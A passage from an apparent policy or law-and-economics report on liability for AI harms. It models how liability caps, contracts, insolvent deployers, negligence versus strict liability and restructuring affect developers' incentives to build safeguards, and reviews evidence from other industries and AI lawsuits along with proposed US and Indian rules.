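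The contract with the developer can create a further gap, because many liability policies exclude obligations that a firm accepted only by contract. The insurer might pay the patient's claim but refuse the developer's claim under an indemnity. Some policies also cover only claims made during the policy year, while a patient may have ten years from launch to sue. A deployer that closes its app and cancels its policy in the third year could leave seven years of possible claims without cover.

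### When an AI agent loses a customer's money

An AI agent can carry out tasks such as shopping or paying bills. If a patient asks an agent to pay a €90 pharmacy bill and it sends €9,000 to the wrong account, she has no claim under the Directive, because nobody is injured and no property or data is damaged. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money that agents lose. Whether she can recover the money depends mainly on her contracts.

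Developers' terms put most of this risk on the user. Under OpenAI's November 2026 service terms, users are responsible for transactions its agents make for them and must monitor their accounts. ConductAtlas dates the new responsibilities to 30 September 2026. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all actions they direct its models to take, and forbid them to rely on its services to buy or sell securities. An American user who lost $9,000 and managed to prove a breach would still be limited to the caps of $240 or $120.

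The user's bank may not help either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that such losses would fall on customers who give an agent their login details. American payment rules give the bank some support, because they protect customers against unauthorised transfers but generally not against transfers by a person the customer gave access to, unless she has told the bank to stop them. The customer could argue that software is not a person, but her choice to give it her password might weaken that argument.

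European consumers have better arguments because EU law on digital services gives them remedies, such as a price reduction, when a service does not work as it should, and courts can disregard unfair terms. Whether the patient can also recover the lost €9,000 as damages depends on national contract law.

If the pharmacy itself supplied the agent, it might refund the €9,000 to keep its customer and then claim the money from the developer. The claim is below the €12,000 cap, but the "as is" disclaimer might block it, because the pharmacy would first have to find a promise that the developer had broken.

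## Calculating whether a structure weakens the incentive to take care

A cap on the developer's liability may make no difference to patients' safety if it leaves most of a €200,000 loss with a deployer that can pay it. If the deployer has only €50,000, the same cap may lead the developer to skip a safeguard that would have prevented the overdose. Economists have a fairly simple model for telling these cases apart.

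### The developer's calculation

The Harvard law professor Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with a firm that chooses how much to spend on care, x. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x), although each extra euro usually helps less than the one before. If an accident causes harm H, the total cost to society is x + p(x)·H, and the best level of care makes that sum as small as possible. The developer minimises its own costs instead:

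x + s·p(x)·H

Here s is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay. Under strict liability with s equal to 1, the developer's sum is the same as society's, so it chooses the best level of care. When s is below 1, care costs the same but saves the developer less, so it stops spending once another euro of care would save it less than a euro in damages. A developer that pays a quarter of the harm therefore stops when another euro would still prevent almost four euros of harm to patients.

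The share s is usually smaller than the share a court would award, because some patients never sue and others cannot prove their case. If 60% of injured patients sue and half of them win full damages, s is 0.3. Distance can lower s further. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, where the American company's responsibility for wrong advice remains unsettled. In principle, courts could correct for the missing claims by dividing damages by the chance that the developer has to pay. Shavell considers this one of the few good reasons for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

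Suppose a safeguard, such as an automatic check on every dose, costs the developer €1,000,000 a year and cuts injuries across all deployers from 20 a year to 5. Preventing 15 injuries at €200,000 each avoids €3,000,000 in losses a year. A developer that bears the full loss will build the safeguard. If it bears only part of the loss and has to decide on its own, it will build the safeguard only if its share is at least a third, or about €66,667 per injury.

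The table assumes strict liability and patients who collect everything the law allows. Each injury involves a different deployer, with its own contract.

| Arrangement | Developer pays per injury | Developer saves by preventing 15 injuries | Does it build the safeguard alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bears the whole loss | €200,000 | €3,000,000 | Yes |
| The deployer pays €50,000 and the developer pays the rest | €150,000 | €2,250,000 | Yes |
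| The developer owes only a 30% share | €60,000 | €900,000 | No |
| The deployer pays the patient and recovers €12,000 under the cap | €12,000 | €180,000 | No |
| Only the deployer is liable, with no recourse | €0 | €0 | No |

If only the deployers are liable and each can pay €50,000 per injury, the safeguard saves them €750,000, so they will not offer to pay its full cost. Even if the developer also pays €12,000 per injury under the cap, the safeguard saves the firms only €930,000 in total, which is €70,000 less than it costs.

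A structure can lower s without changing this decision. If restructuring cuts a developer's expected share from 70% to 50%, the safeguard still saves it €1,500,000, so the developer still builds it. But it would drop a safeguard that costs €1,800,000 and prevents the same 15 injuries, because the saving from preventing them has fallen from €2,100,000 to €1,500,000. Showing that a structure weakens care therefore requires finding precautions whose cost lies between the old saving and the new one.

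### When prices carry liability back to the developer

The best counterargument is that it may not matter which firm the law makes liable. Suppose 100 deployers of equal size use the model, all of them can pay damages in full, and they know how often it makes dangerous errors. If only the deployers are liable, each expects to pay €40,000 a year in damages without the safeguard and €10,000 with it. Each would pay up to €30,000 more for a model with the safeguard, and building it costs the developer only €10,000 per deployer. A developer that refused to build the safeguard would lose customers to one that built it.

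If the law makes the developer liable instead, the developer builds the safeguard to reduce its own damages. In a competitive market, it adds €20,000 to each deployer's price, half for the safeguard and half for damages for the injuries that still happen. Each deployer's total cost is €20,000 either way, and the patients are equally safe.

This reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how people bargain over harm. In Shavell's version of the standard example, a factory's smoke causes $1,000 of harm and a $100 filter would prevent it. Even if the factory owes nothing, its neighbour would pay for the filter. The classic reference for defective products is Hamada's *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (1976). Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) cites it for the point that well-functioning markets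 largely address injuries to a product's own buyers, who will pay more for a safer product.

If this argument holds, letting patients sue the developer as well as a solvent deployer would mainly add legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. The €12,000 cap would also be harmless, because a deployer that accepted it would pay a lower price and still insist on a safe model. Like the argument from freedom of contract, this one applies better to a hospital chain than to a small medication app.

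### Deployers that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. If each of the 100 deployers has only €50,000, its expected damages are €10,000 a year without the safeguard and €2,500 with it. It will pay at most €7,500 more for the safer model, but the safeguard costs €10,000 per deployer. Bargaining does not help, because the safeguard is worth buying only if the patients' uncompensated losses are counted, and the patients are not part of the negotiation.

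Limited assets also keep too many firms in the market. A deployer that earns €25,000 a year before paying damages, and whose app causes €40,000 of expected harm, should close the app or make it safer. If it expects to pay only €10,000 in damages, it stays in business and makes €15,000.

Such a deployer may also choose not to buy insurance. If it has €50,000 and insures itself for €200,000, three quarters of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Shavell found that below a certain level of wealth, even a risk-averse firm prefers no cover.

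Developers can be judgment-proof too. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company cannot lose more in damages than its total resources, so damages give it no financial reason to avoid harm beyond that amount. A developer worth €10 billion that risks causing a €50 billion disaster has an s of at most 0.2, however strict the law is. Making the developer liable therefore works much better for overdoses than for catastrophes. For catastrophes, van der Merwe and colleagues would add safety regulation.

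### Victims outside the contract and risks the buyer cannot see

A patient who pays for an app can switch to a safer one, but a child whose parent uses the app cannot, and neither can a pharmacy customer who never learns that software calculated the dose. Injuries to the child or the customer affect the price of the model only if someone in the supply chain has to pay compensation.

Hay and Spier studied this situation with a manufacturer, a user and an outsider whom the user injures. If users can pay in full for the harm they cause, holding only them liable gives the best result, because they take care and demand safe products. If they cannot, they are careless, manufacturers sell them unsafe products and too many people buy. An injury to an outsider therefore does not by itself justify a claim against the developer, but the case for one becomes strong when the deployer also cannot pay in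 full.

The counterargument also fails when buyers cannot tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one. In Shavell's model, if buyers know only the average risk across the market and manufacturers are not liable, no manufacturer spends anything on care, because it cannot charge more for a safer product. The same reasoning applies to solvent deployers choosing an AI model. An error that occurs once in a million answers will not show up in a week's trial, so deployers cannot tell whether a developer has spent €1,000,000 on preventing it or nothing.

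A developer could advertise that its model is safe by accepting more liability. If it raised its cap from €12,000 to €200,000, a developer with a dangerous model could not afford to match it. But this only works if deployers value the higher cap. A deployer that believes injuries are a tenth as common as they really are expects the safeguard to save it €3,000 a year instead of €30,000, so it chooses the cheaper contract. Low caps are therefore weak evidence that the parties understood the risk and allocated it sensibly.

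### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

The calculation so far is for strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that builds the safeguard owes nothing for the five injuries that still happen, while one that skips it may owe damages for all 20, or €4,000,000. The developer will therefore build the safeguard even if it expects to pay only a quarter of that amount. Shavell concluded for this reason that limited assets weaken care less under negligence than under strict liability.

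The size of this advantage depends on how courts treat causation. The safeguard would have prevented 15 of the 20 injuries, but perhaps nobody can tell which. Each patient then has a 75% chance of being one of the 15. That meets the usual more-likely-than-not test, so the developer pays all 20. If the court instead awarded each patient 75% of her loss, the developer would owe €3,000,000 and would again build the safeguard only if it expected to bear a third.

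The result can reverse when care, such as safety testing, costs money rather than effort. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a firm that cannot pay in full then takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell's survey helps explain why. A firm that may lose everything in a lawsuit gives up less by spending money on safety, because it might have lost that money anyway. But if the chance of such a lawsuit is 1%, a euro of care still costs the firm 99 cents on average, so the effect is small for rare accidents.

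A more serious weakness of negligence is that it does little to stop developers from selling a model too widely. After the developer builds the safeguard, the model still causes €1,000,000 of harm a year, and the developer pays for none of it. Each deployer therefore pays €10,000 too little for the model, and firms will use it for some tasks where it does more harm than good. Courts examine how carefully a developer built its model, but seldom whether it should have sold the model so widely. Under strict liability, the price includes the cost of the remaining injuries.

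Courts also need more information under negligence, because they have to weigh a safeguard's cost against the injuries it prevents. Some kinds of care leave little evidence for a court to examine, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example, or perhaps how seriously an AI developer's staff take an odd test result. If developers cannot predict what standard a court will set, they may be too careful.

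For a dosing tool from a well-funded developer, strict liability seems to create the better incentive. The court only has to measure the harm, and the developer, which knows most about possible safeguards, decides which are worth their cost. A negligence rule is more useful when the developer is small, because even a firm with limited assets has a strong reason to meet a clear standard.

### Whether it pays to look for errors

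A common argument for strict liability is that negligence rewards ignorance, because a developer that studies its model's errors also creates evidence against itself.

Whether the argument holds depends on what the court expects the developer to know. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model contains an error that would cause 15 injuries. A study costing €100,000 would reveal the error, and the developer could then correct it for €1,000,000. The study and any correction would cost €300,000 on average, while doing nothing would cause €600,000 of expected harm.

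- Under strict liability, a developer that bears the full loss does the study and saves €300,000.
- If a court holds developers responsible only for errors they knew about, ignorance costs the developer nothing and it skips the study.
- If a court also treats failure to test as careless, ignorance costs €600,000 and the developer does the study.

Strict liability does not guarantee testing either. A developer that bears 40% of the loss would correct a known error, because the correction costs €1,000,000 and its share of the harm is €1,200,000. But it would not look for the error, because the study and any correction would cost €300,000 on average and save it only €240,000. With these figures, it would have a reason to look only if it bore more than half the loss.

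*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier theory, including *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). In those models, strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about a risk, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Firms may investigate too much under negligence, because learning how to meet the standard lets them avoid liability altogether. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can make ignorance attractive under either rule. A firm that knows nothing about its risk can insure at an average price, whereas one that investigates may discover that it faces much higher costs.

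*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) argues that American product liability already pushes firms to gather evidence. Drug makers must keep watching for side effects after approval, and lawsuits have uncovered dangers that regulators missed. The *Restatement (Third)* supports a duty to warn after sale when the seller knows "or reasonably should know" of a substantial risk, so a seller gains much less by not looking for risks. Negligence therefore discourages testing when liability depends on actual knowledge, but mostly does not when the rule includes a duty to test. In practice, a developer may still worry that a jury will find an internal report of known errors more damning than a missing test.

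### Giving both firms a reason to be careful

A rule that makes the developer pay for all the harm can instead weaken the deployers' incentive to take care. Suppose deployers can prevent three of the five remaining injuries by having their apps ask for the patient's weight. This costs each deployer €1,000 a year, or €100,000 in total, and prevents €600,000 of harm. If the developer pays for every injury and has no recourse against the deployers, they save nothing by asking, and some will leave the question out to make their apps quicker to use.

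Recourse gives deployers a reason to include the question in their apps. If the developer can recover up to €50,000 per injury from a deployer whose app omitted it, preventing three injuries saves the deployers €150,000, or €1,500 each, which is more than the question costs. Even a deployer that could never compensate a patient in full can therefore lose enough to make cheap precautions worthwhile.

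If asking the question cost each deployer €2,000, it would still be well worth doing, but recourse would no longer be enough to make deployers ask it. The developer, which bears the other €150,000 of each loss, would then have a reason to require deployers by contract to ask it. The developer can enforce that requirement through an API but not after an open release, so recourse matters more for open models, provided the developer can find the deployer.

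Splitting every loss in fixed shares works less well. If each firm always pays half, each stops spending on care when another euro would still prevent almost two euros of harm. Shavell shows that such a rule cannot give two firms acting separately the right incentive, because each would need to bear the whole loss. A rule based on fault can, since a firm that was careless when the other was careful pays for everything. Recourse should therefore depend on what each firm did wrong. Courts then still have to judge care, but in a dispute between two companies that hold the logs and test results, so the patient does not have to obtain them.

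Hay and Spier propose a rule that doesn't require judging fault. The user pays first, up to what it can afford, and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the medication case, the deployer would pay €50,000 and the developer €150,000. Deployers would then have some reason to be careful. Together, the two sides would face the full €3,000,000 that the safeguard saves, so the developer would build it.

The rule can work badly when customers differ in how much harm they cause. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm that they cannot pay for. If the manufacturer covers the harm, it has to charge $13, the harmless buyers leave, and the price for those who remain rises to $310. A developer that charged translation apps and dosing apps the same price could likewise drive away the translation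 apps. An API developer can reduce the problem by charging more for medical use, but a developer that gives its weights away cannot.

Charging dosing apps more also has a drawback, which Shavell credits to the economist Pitchford. With the safeguard in place, the developer would expect to cover €750,000 of shortfalls a year, or €7,500 per deployer. If the developer adds this €7,500 to the price, a deployer with €50,000 has only €42,500 left to lose, so it has slightly less reason to ask for the patient's weight.

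## Checking whether firms restructure to escape liability

A developer could gain by leaving risky uses of its model to deployers that cannot pay damages, but that does not prove that any developer has done so. Economists have looked for this behaviour mainly in polluting industries, where governments record the spills and the firms responsible. Some studies test whether firms move risky work elsewhere, and others test whether firms take less care once they are protected from liability.

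### Small firms in hazardous industries

The best-known evidence that firms move risky work to escape liability comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards that cause disease long after workers are exposed. The delay gives a large company time to hand the dangerous work to a small one, which may have closed before anyone sues.

Ringleb and Wiggins used data on small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980 to link the liability changes of the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations in risky sectors. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their estimate that the wish to evade liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.

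The main weakness is that a count of new firms does not show where their work came from. A new chemical company may have taken over a dangerous process from a larger firm, or it may have no connection with a larger firm. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares American states as they changed their pollution laws, also casts some doubt on the estimate. It found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It found that strict liability reduced toxic releases, but this result appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability.

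### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits and let states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states put no limit on corporate liability. Industry groups warned that large oil companies would leave American shipping to small operators with bad ships and few assets.

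Brooks found the opposite in cargo records for 1982 to 1996. Roughly the 20 largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. Brooks compared this with the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed much. The large companies' tanker shipments there rose by 12% from 1989 to 1990 and fell back by 1991, while their American tanker shipments rose by 114%.

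Brooks's explanation is that a company that hires a careless contractor can still be held liable for the contractor's spill or have its reputation damaged by it. In his numerical example, an accident costs 1,000 and the contractor has only 500. Hiring the contractor pays if the company's chance of having to cover the rest is below 70%. If the accident costs 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore give a company a reason to bring risky work back in-house.

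The oil companies still tried to protect themselves in other ways. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, and Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. Exxon gave its shipping subsidiary an unrelated name, citing the new law as one reason but denying that it wanted to avoid liability.

The speed of the change is a reason for caution. The large companies' share of cargo more than doubled in the year Congress passed the law, yet their share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1993. They could have chartered ships quickly, but part of the increase might also reflect a change in which firm the records listed as the operator. Because individual companies' records are confidential, Brooks had only totals for the whole group, which cannot show which companies changed their behavior or why.

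### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Texas had thousands of small oil and gas producers, some of which went out of business without sealing their wells. A 2001 law required all these small producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for environmental damage if the producer does not. The requirement applied to each firm when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used administrative records to study the effects of the requirement.

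The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had a bond with that of similar firms that did not yet need one. Boomhower's online appendix gives the figures:

- Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28.3% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate was about 7% in both years.
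- The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5%.
- Departing firms had abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month. Afterwards they abandoned about three.
- The rate of well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69%.

Violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not large ones, and the drillers with the worst records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

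The comparison between renewal months provides convincing evidence on output, but the safety results come mostly from comparing Texas before and after the law. In a separate check, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 66% using the Texas data alone, but by only 51% with Louisiana as a control. The study measures what happens when a state makes it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy, but it does not establish that firms had stayed small in order to escape liability.

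Sales of old wells provide more direct evidence of firms transferring liability. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold, often to low-revenue firms. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than unsold idle wells.

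The sellers' motives are harder to establish, because the same sale can save costs and leave the public with the cleanup. A small operator may run an old well more cheaply, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production.

### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

The best evidence that protection from liability weakens care comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021), which studies the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). In that case, the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site. The parent is liable as the site's operator only if it ran the facility directly. The ruling gave parents new protection in regions where appeals courts had used a broader test, but changed little where courts already used a narrow one.

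Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants with the same parent. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, while their output stayed about the same. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts.

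These parent companies did not have to restructure, because they already owned the subsidiaries. The study therefore provides little evidence about why companies create subsidiaries. Its other main weaknesses are that plants report their own emissions and that the regions may have differed in other ways after 1998.

A later ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, allows a test in the other direction because it made it harder for companies to shed cleanup duties in bankruptcy. This gave their creditors a reason to press for less pollution. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that the affected companies then reduced their pollution.

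### What carries over to AI

Across these industries, the evidence that firms protected from liability take less care is stronger than the evidence that firms restructure to gain that protection. For AI, the most useful distinction is between large and small firms.

Frontier developers resemble the large oil companies in being rich and well known, and a serious injury involving their model makes the news even when another firm's brand is on the app. Brooks's reasoning also applies to the medication assistant. Suppose the developer's own app asks for each patient's weight and causes two injuries a year, for which the developer pays €400,000 in total. If the developer instead leaves the market to deployers that do not ask, there are five injuries a year. For each injury, the deployer pays €50,000, and the developer pays the other €150,000 if the patient can recover damages from it. Leaving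 the market to deployers therefore lowers the developer's damages only if patients can recover from the developer in fewer than about 53% of cases.

Many deployers are more like the small Texas drillers. Requiring a bond or insurance might push the most careless out of the market, as it did in Texas. But Texas already licensed every producer and knew where the wells were, whereas nobody has a similar list of firms that have downloaded an open model.

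The parallel with Ringleb and Wiggins is weaker still, because the diseases they studied took years to appear, whereas an overdose usually becomes apparent within hours or days. A small deployer therefore has less time to disappear before the patient sues, although it may still have no money to pay her. However, a patient may never learn which model produced her dose, while an oil spill is hard to miss.

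### Why developers choose a form of supply

No study has measured whether liability influenced an AI developer's choice between an API, a device and open weights. The evidence is mostly what companies have said, and they usually give other reasons for their choices.

When OpenAI launched its first API in June 2020, it said it had not published the models instead because selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most firms to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping technical details secret. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open release would help Meta avoid depending on competitors' closed systems, and that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Apple and Google cite privacy, speed and offline use as reasons for running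 models on phones.

These explanations are plausible because they fit how each company makes money. But they are incomplete evidence. A company that had chosen its structure to avoid injury claims would be unlikely to say so publicly, because plaintiffs would quote the statement against it.

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, kept GPT-3 behind an API in 2020 and released new open-weight models in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January 2025 that the company needed a different open-source strategy, and OpenAI announced its plans in March. Both statements came before the *Garcia* ruling made hosted chatbots look riskier, though the release itself followed the ruling by less than three months. OpenAI also kept its hosted products, so the release did not reduce its existing risk.

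Legal risk has clearly affected where Meta released some of its models. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The licence for those models, part of Llama 3.2, then excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. However, the dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' data, and Meta changed where it offered the models rather than the form in which it supplied them.

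Character Technologies, founded by former Google employees, comes closest to the spin-offs that Ringleb and Wiggins had in mind. One founder, Noam Shazeer, later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He was describing a concern about reputation, which is related to liability but much broader. Garcia alleged that the start-up had let Google develop technology that Google considered too dangerous to release itself, but the case settled before a court tested this claim.

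Developers have also lobbied over liability bills, sometimes warning that new rules would end open releases. The tanker owners made similar threats in 1990, but most kept serving American ports, and some of the few that stopped soon returned. Such warnings show that a company cares about liability, but they don't reliably predict what it will do.

Developers may also have little need to restructure, because adding a liability cap to a contract is far cheaper than building a new business model. If so, researchers should expect to find liability avoidance in contracts first.

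### Safety changes after lawsuits

There is more evidence that AI companies changed their safeguards after families sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuits may have prompted the changes, but the companies came under other pressures at almost the same time.

| Company | Lawsuit | Safety change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 22 October 2024: Garcia sues | Same day: it announces new protections for minors and users at risk of self-harm | Press coverage of her son's death |
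| Character.AI | 9 December 2024: two Texas families sue | 12 December 2024: it announces a separate model for under-18s | 12 December 2024: Texas's attorney general announces an investigation |
| OpenAI | 26 August 2025: the Raine family sues | 29 September 2025: it introduces parental controls | September 2025: the Federal Trade Commission demands information, and the Senate holds a hearing |
| Character.AI | *Garcia* continues after the May 2025 ruling | 29 October 2025: it announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | October 2025: California enacts a chatbot law, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors |

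OpenAI introduced its parental controls 34 days after the Raine family sued, long before any court could rule on the claims. It had published a plan for them on the day of the suit. The threat of damages may have mattered, but the newspaper coverage and the prospect of losing parents' trust may have mattered too.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat is even harder to attribute to liability. It came a year after Garcia sued, but only 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after the senators introduced their bill. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

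Meta's experience suggests that publicity can be enough to change a firm's behaviour. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, after questions from a senator but without a court ruling on its chatbots, Meta said it was training them not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers.

However, the effects of lawsuits and publicity are hard to separate. The families' complaints made private conversations public, and journalists and legislators relied on them. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025. A lawsuit can therefore make a company more careful even if the family would have lost in court, so the legal rule may have had less effect than the dates suggest.

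In each of these cases, the company changed its safeguards and kept its hosted app. The law is meant to encourage this response, but the only evidence of the changes comes from announcements. No study has measured whether the changes reduced injuries, and a teenager can evade an age limit by lying about their age.

### A study that could settle the matter

The Directive applies only to products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026, which gives researchers a good opportunity to check whether firms restructure to escape liability. Researchers could compare apps that can injure people, such as medication assistants, with apps whose mistakes cost only money, such as bookkeeping assistants. Both groups benefit from the same progress in AI, but the Directive covers only the first group's typical losses. Comparing countries would not work well, because developers often supply the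 same model everywhere and a safeguard built for patients in Munich also protects patients in Chicago.

Researchers would record how each firm supplies its app, who can pay for an injury, and which contract terms and safeguards are in place. They would also ask each app the same questions every month and count the dangerous errors. They need to start before the Directive applies, because nobody can test a hosted model after its developer retires it.

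If firms restructure to avoid liability, the injury-prone apps should shift towards deployers with few assets or towards non-commercial open releases, and the bookkeeping apps should not. An unusual number of launches just before 9 December would also suggest avoidance. If the Directive makes firms take more care instead, the injury-prone apps should gain safeguards without changing how they are supplied.

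The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the share of apps that check their answers before displaying them rises from 40% to 60% among medication apps and from 40% to 50% among bookkeeping apps. The estimated effect of the Directive is the difference between these increases, 10 percentage points. With separate random samples of 200 apps per group before and after, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With samples of 800, it is about 7 points.

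The result would be harder to interpret because the AI Act and medical device rules also affect medication apps, and their requirements may change during the study. There are also too few frontier developers to learn much about them from statistics. Internal documents would be more useful for studying those companies, and the lawsuits over ChatGPT may make some public.

The AI exclusions that Verisk drafted for American insurers could provide a second test, more like the one in Texas. Many deployers renew their liability policies once a year, on dates fixed long before the exclusions existed. Researchers could compare deployers that had already lost their cover with similar ones whose renewal was still months away, to see whether the uninsured firms dropped safeguards or closed their apps. The comparison would be fair only if the insurer added the exclusion to every policy at renewal. If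 it started with its riskiest customers, the exclusion would look more harmful than it was.

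## Choosing a rule that does not depend on the label

A legislature can change the rule without knowing why a developer chose an API over a device. In the medication case, €150,000 of the patient's €200,000 loss goes unpaid whenever she can recover only from the deployer, whatever the developer's motive. Some proposals would close this gap by changing what counts as a product. Others would make liability depend on something else, such as how powerful a model is or how many people it injures. Each replaces the old boundary with a new one, so drafters also have to consider how cheaply a firm could cross it.

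### A statute that makes AI systems products

The most direct American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would make every "artificial intelligence system" a product, however the developer delivers it. The definition covers software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions by machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods", which is probably broad enough to include a spreadsheet that calculates drug doses.

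Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, careless warnings and broken express promises. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care and never dealt with the injured person. The patient who used a hosted app would no longer have to compare it to a medicine bottle or a nautical chart. For a design defect, she would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but she could easily describe an app with a dose limit. The bill attaches this requirement to the claim for careless design, and it is unclear whether the requirement also applies to the strict liability claim.

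Deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A court would have to dismiss any other deployer from the case once a solvent developer was a party to it. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could take its place. These rules direct the patient towards the firm that can pay, although she would still collect only €50,000 if the developer could not be made to pay.

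The AI LEAD Act could also reverse one result under the EU Directive. When the deployer switched off the developer's dose check, the developer had a good defence in Europe and the patient recovered only €50,000. Under the bill, a change is a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that supplies an off switch can anticipate its use. The patient could recover the full €200,000 if she showed that a model with such weak protection was already defective when the developer distributed it.

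Contract terms that "unreasonably" limit liability would be unenforceable, including those between developer and deployer. A court would probably not enforce the €12,000 cap, which covers 6% of the loss, but it might enforce a cap of €150,000.

The bill covers open weights because it applies to distribution as well as sale and has no exception for non-commercial releases. A university that posted a dosing model for free would be strictly liable in the United States but protected in the EU. The bill only partly covers internal use. A firm that builds a system for its own use is a developer, but strict liability depends on the system's condition when it is sold or distributed. The contractor injured at the staff clinic would therefore have to prove careless design. The bill counts financial injury as harm, which goes well beyond ordinary tort law, but only attorneys general, individuals and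 groups of individuals may sue. The pharmacy company that lost a week's sales apparently could not sue under the bill.

*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The comparison works well for a dosing tool but less well for open-ended conversation, where the First Amendment may protect the output whatever Congress calls it. The bill includes a finding that it does not implicate expressive speech, but that finding would not bind a court. A better reply to the First Amendment objection is that a claim about a missing dose limit or a faulty unit conversion does not punish anyone for an opinion.

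The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also points out that the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury happened before, which may be unfair to developers that relied on the old law. Congress could fix this by rewriting one section.

BillTrack50's *US S2937* still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. States can take the same approach, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, has a similar outline.

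### Naming services alongside products

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019, in force since July 2020, lets a consumer bring a product liability claim against a manufacturer, a seller or a "product service provider", without defining services as products. The advantage is that a patient can complain about a faulty pill dispenser and the faulty service behind it in one case, before a consumer commission that is meant to be cheaper and simpler than a court.

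The two kinds of defendant face slightly different tests. A manufacturer is liable for defects in manufacture or design. A service provider is liable if its service fell below the quality that a law or contract requires, if it was negligent or withheld information, if its warnings were inadequate, or if it broke an express promise. Where no law sets a standard for AI dosing and the contract promises nothing, the patient has to prove negligence. A legislature can supply the missing standard, for instance by requiring dosing software to match the official maximum doses.

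The Act also keeps part of the old boundary between products and services. It defines a product service provider as someone who provides a service in respect of a product, and its definition of a product refers to articles and substances in a gaseous, liquid or solid state. These definitions cover a model that serves a dispenser but fit poorly with a hosted app that has no device, so a patient harmed by the app would probably have to bring an ordinary complaint about a deficient service, which the Act also allows.

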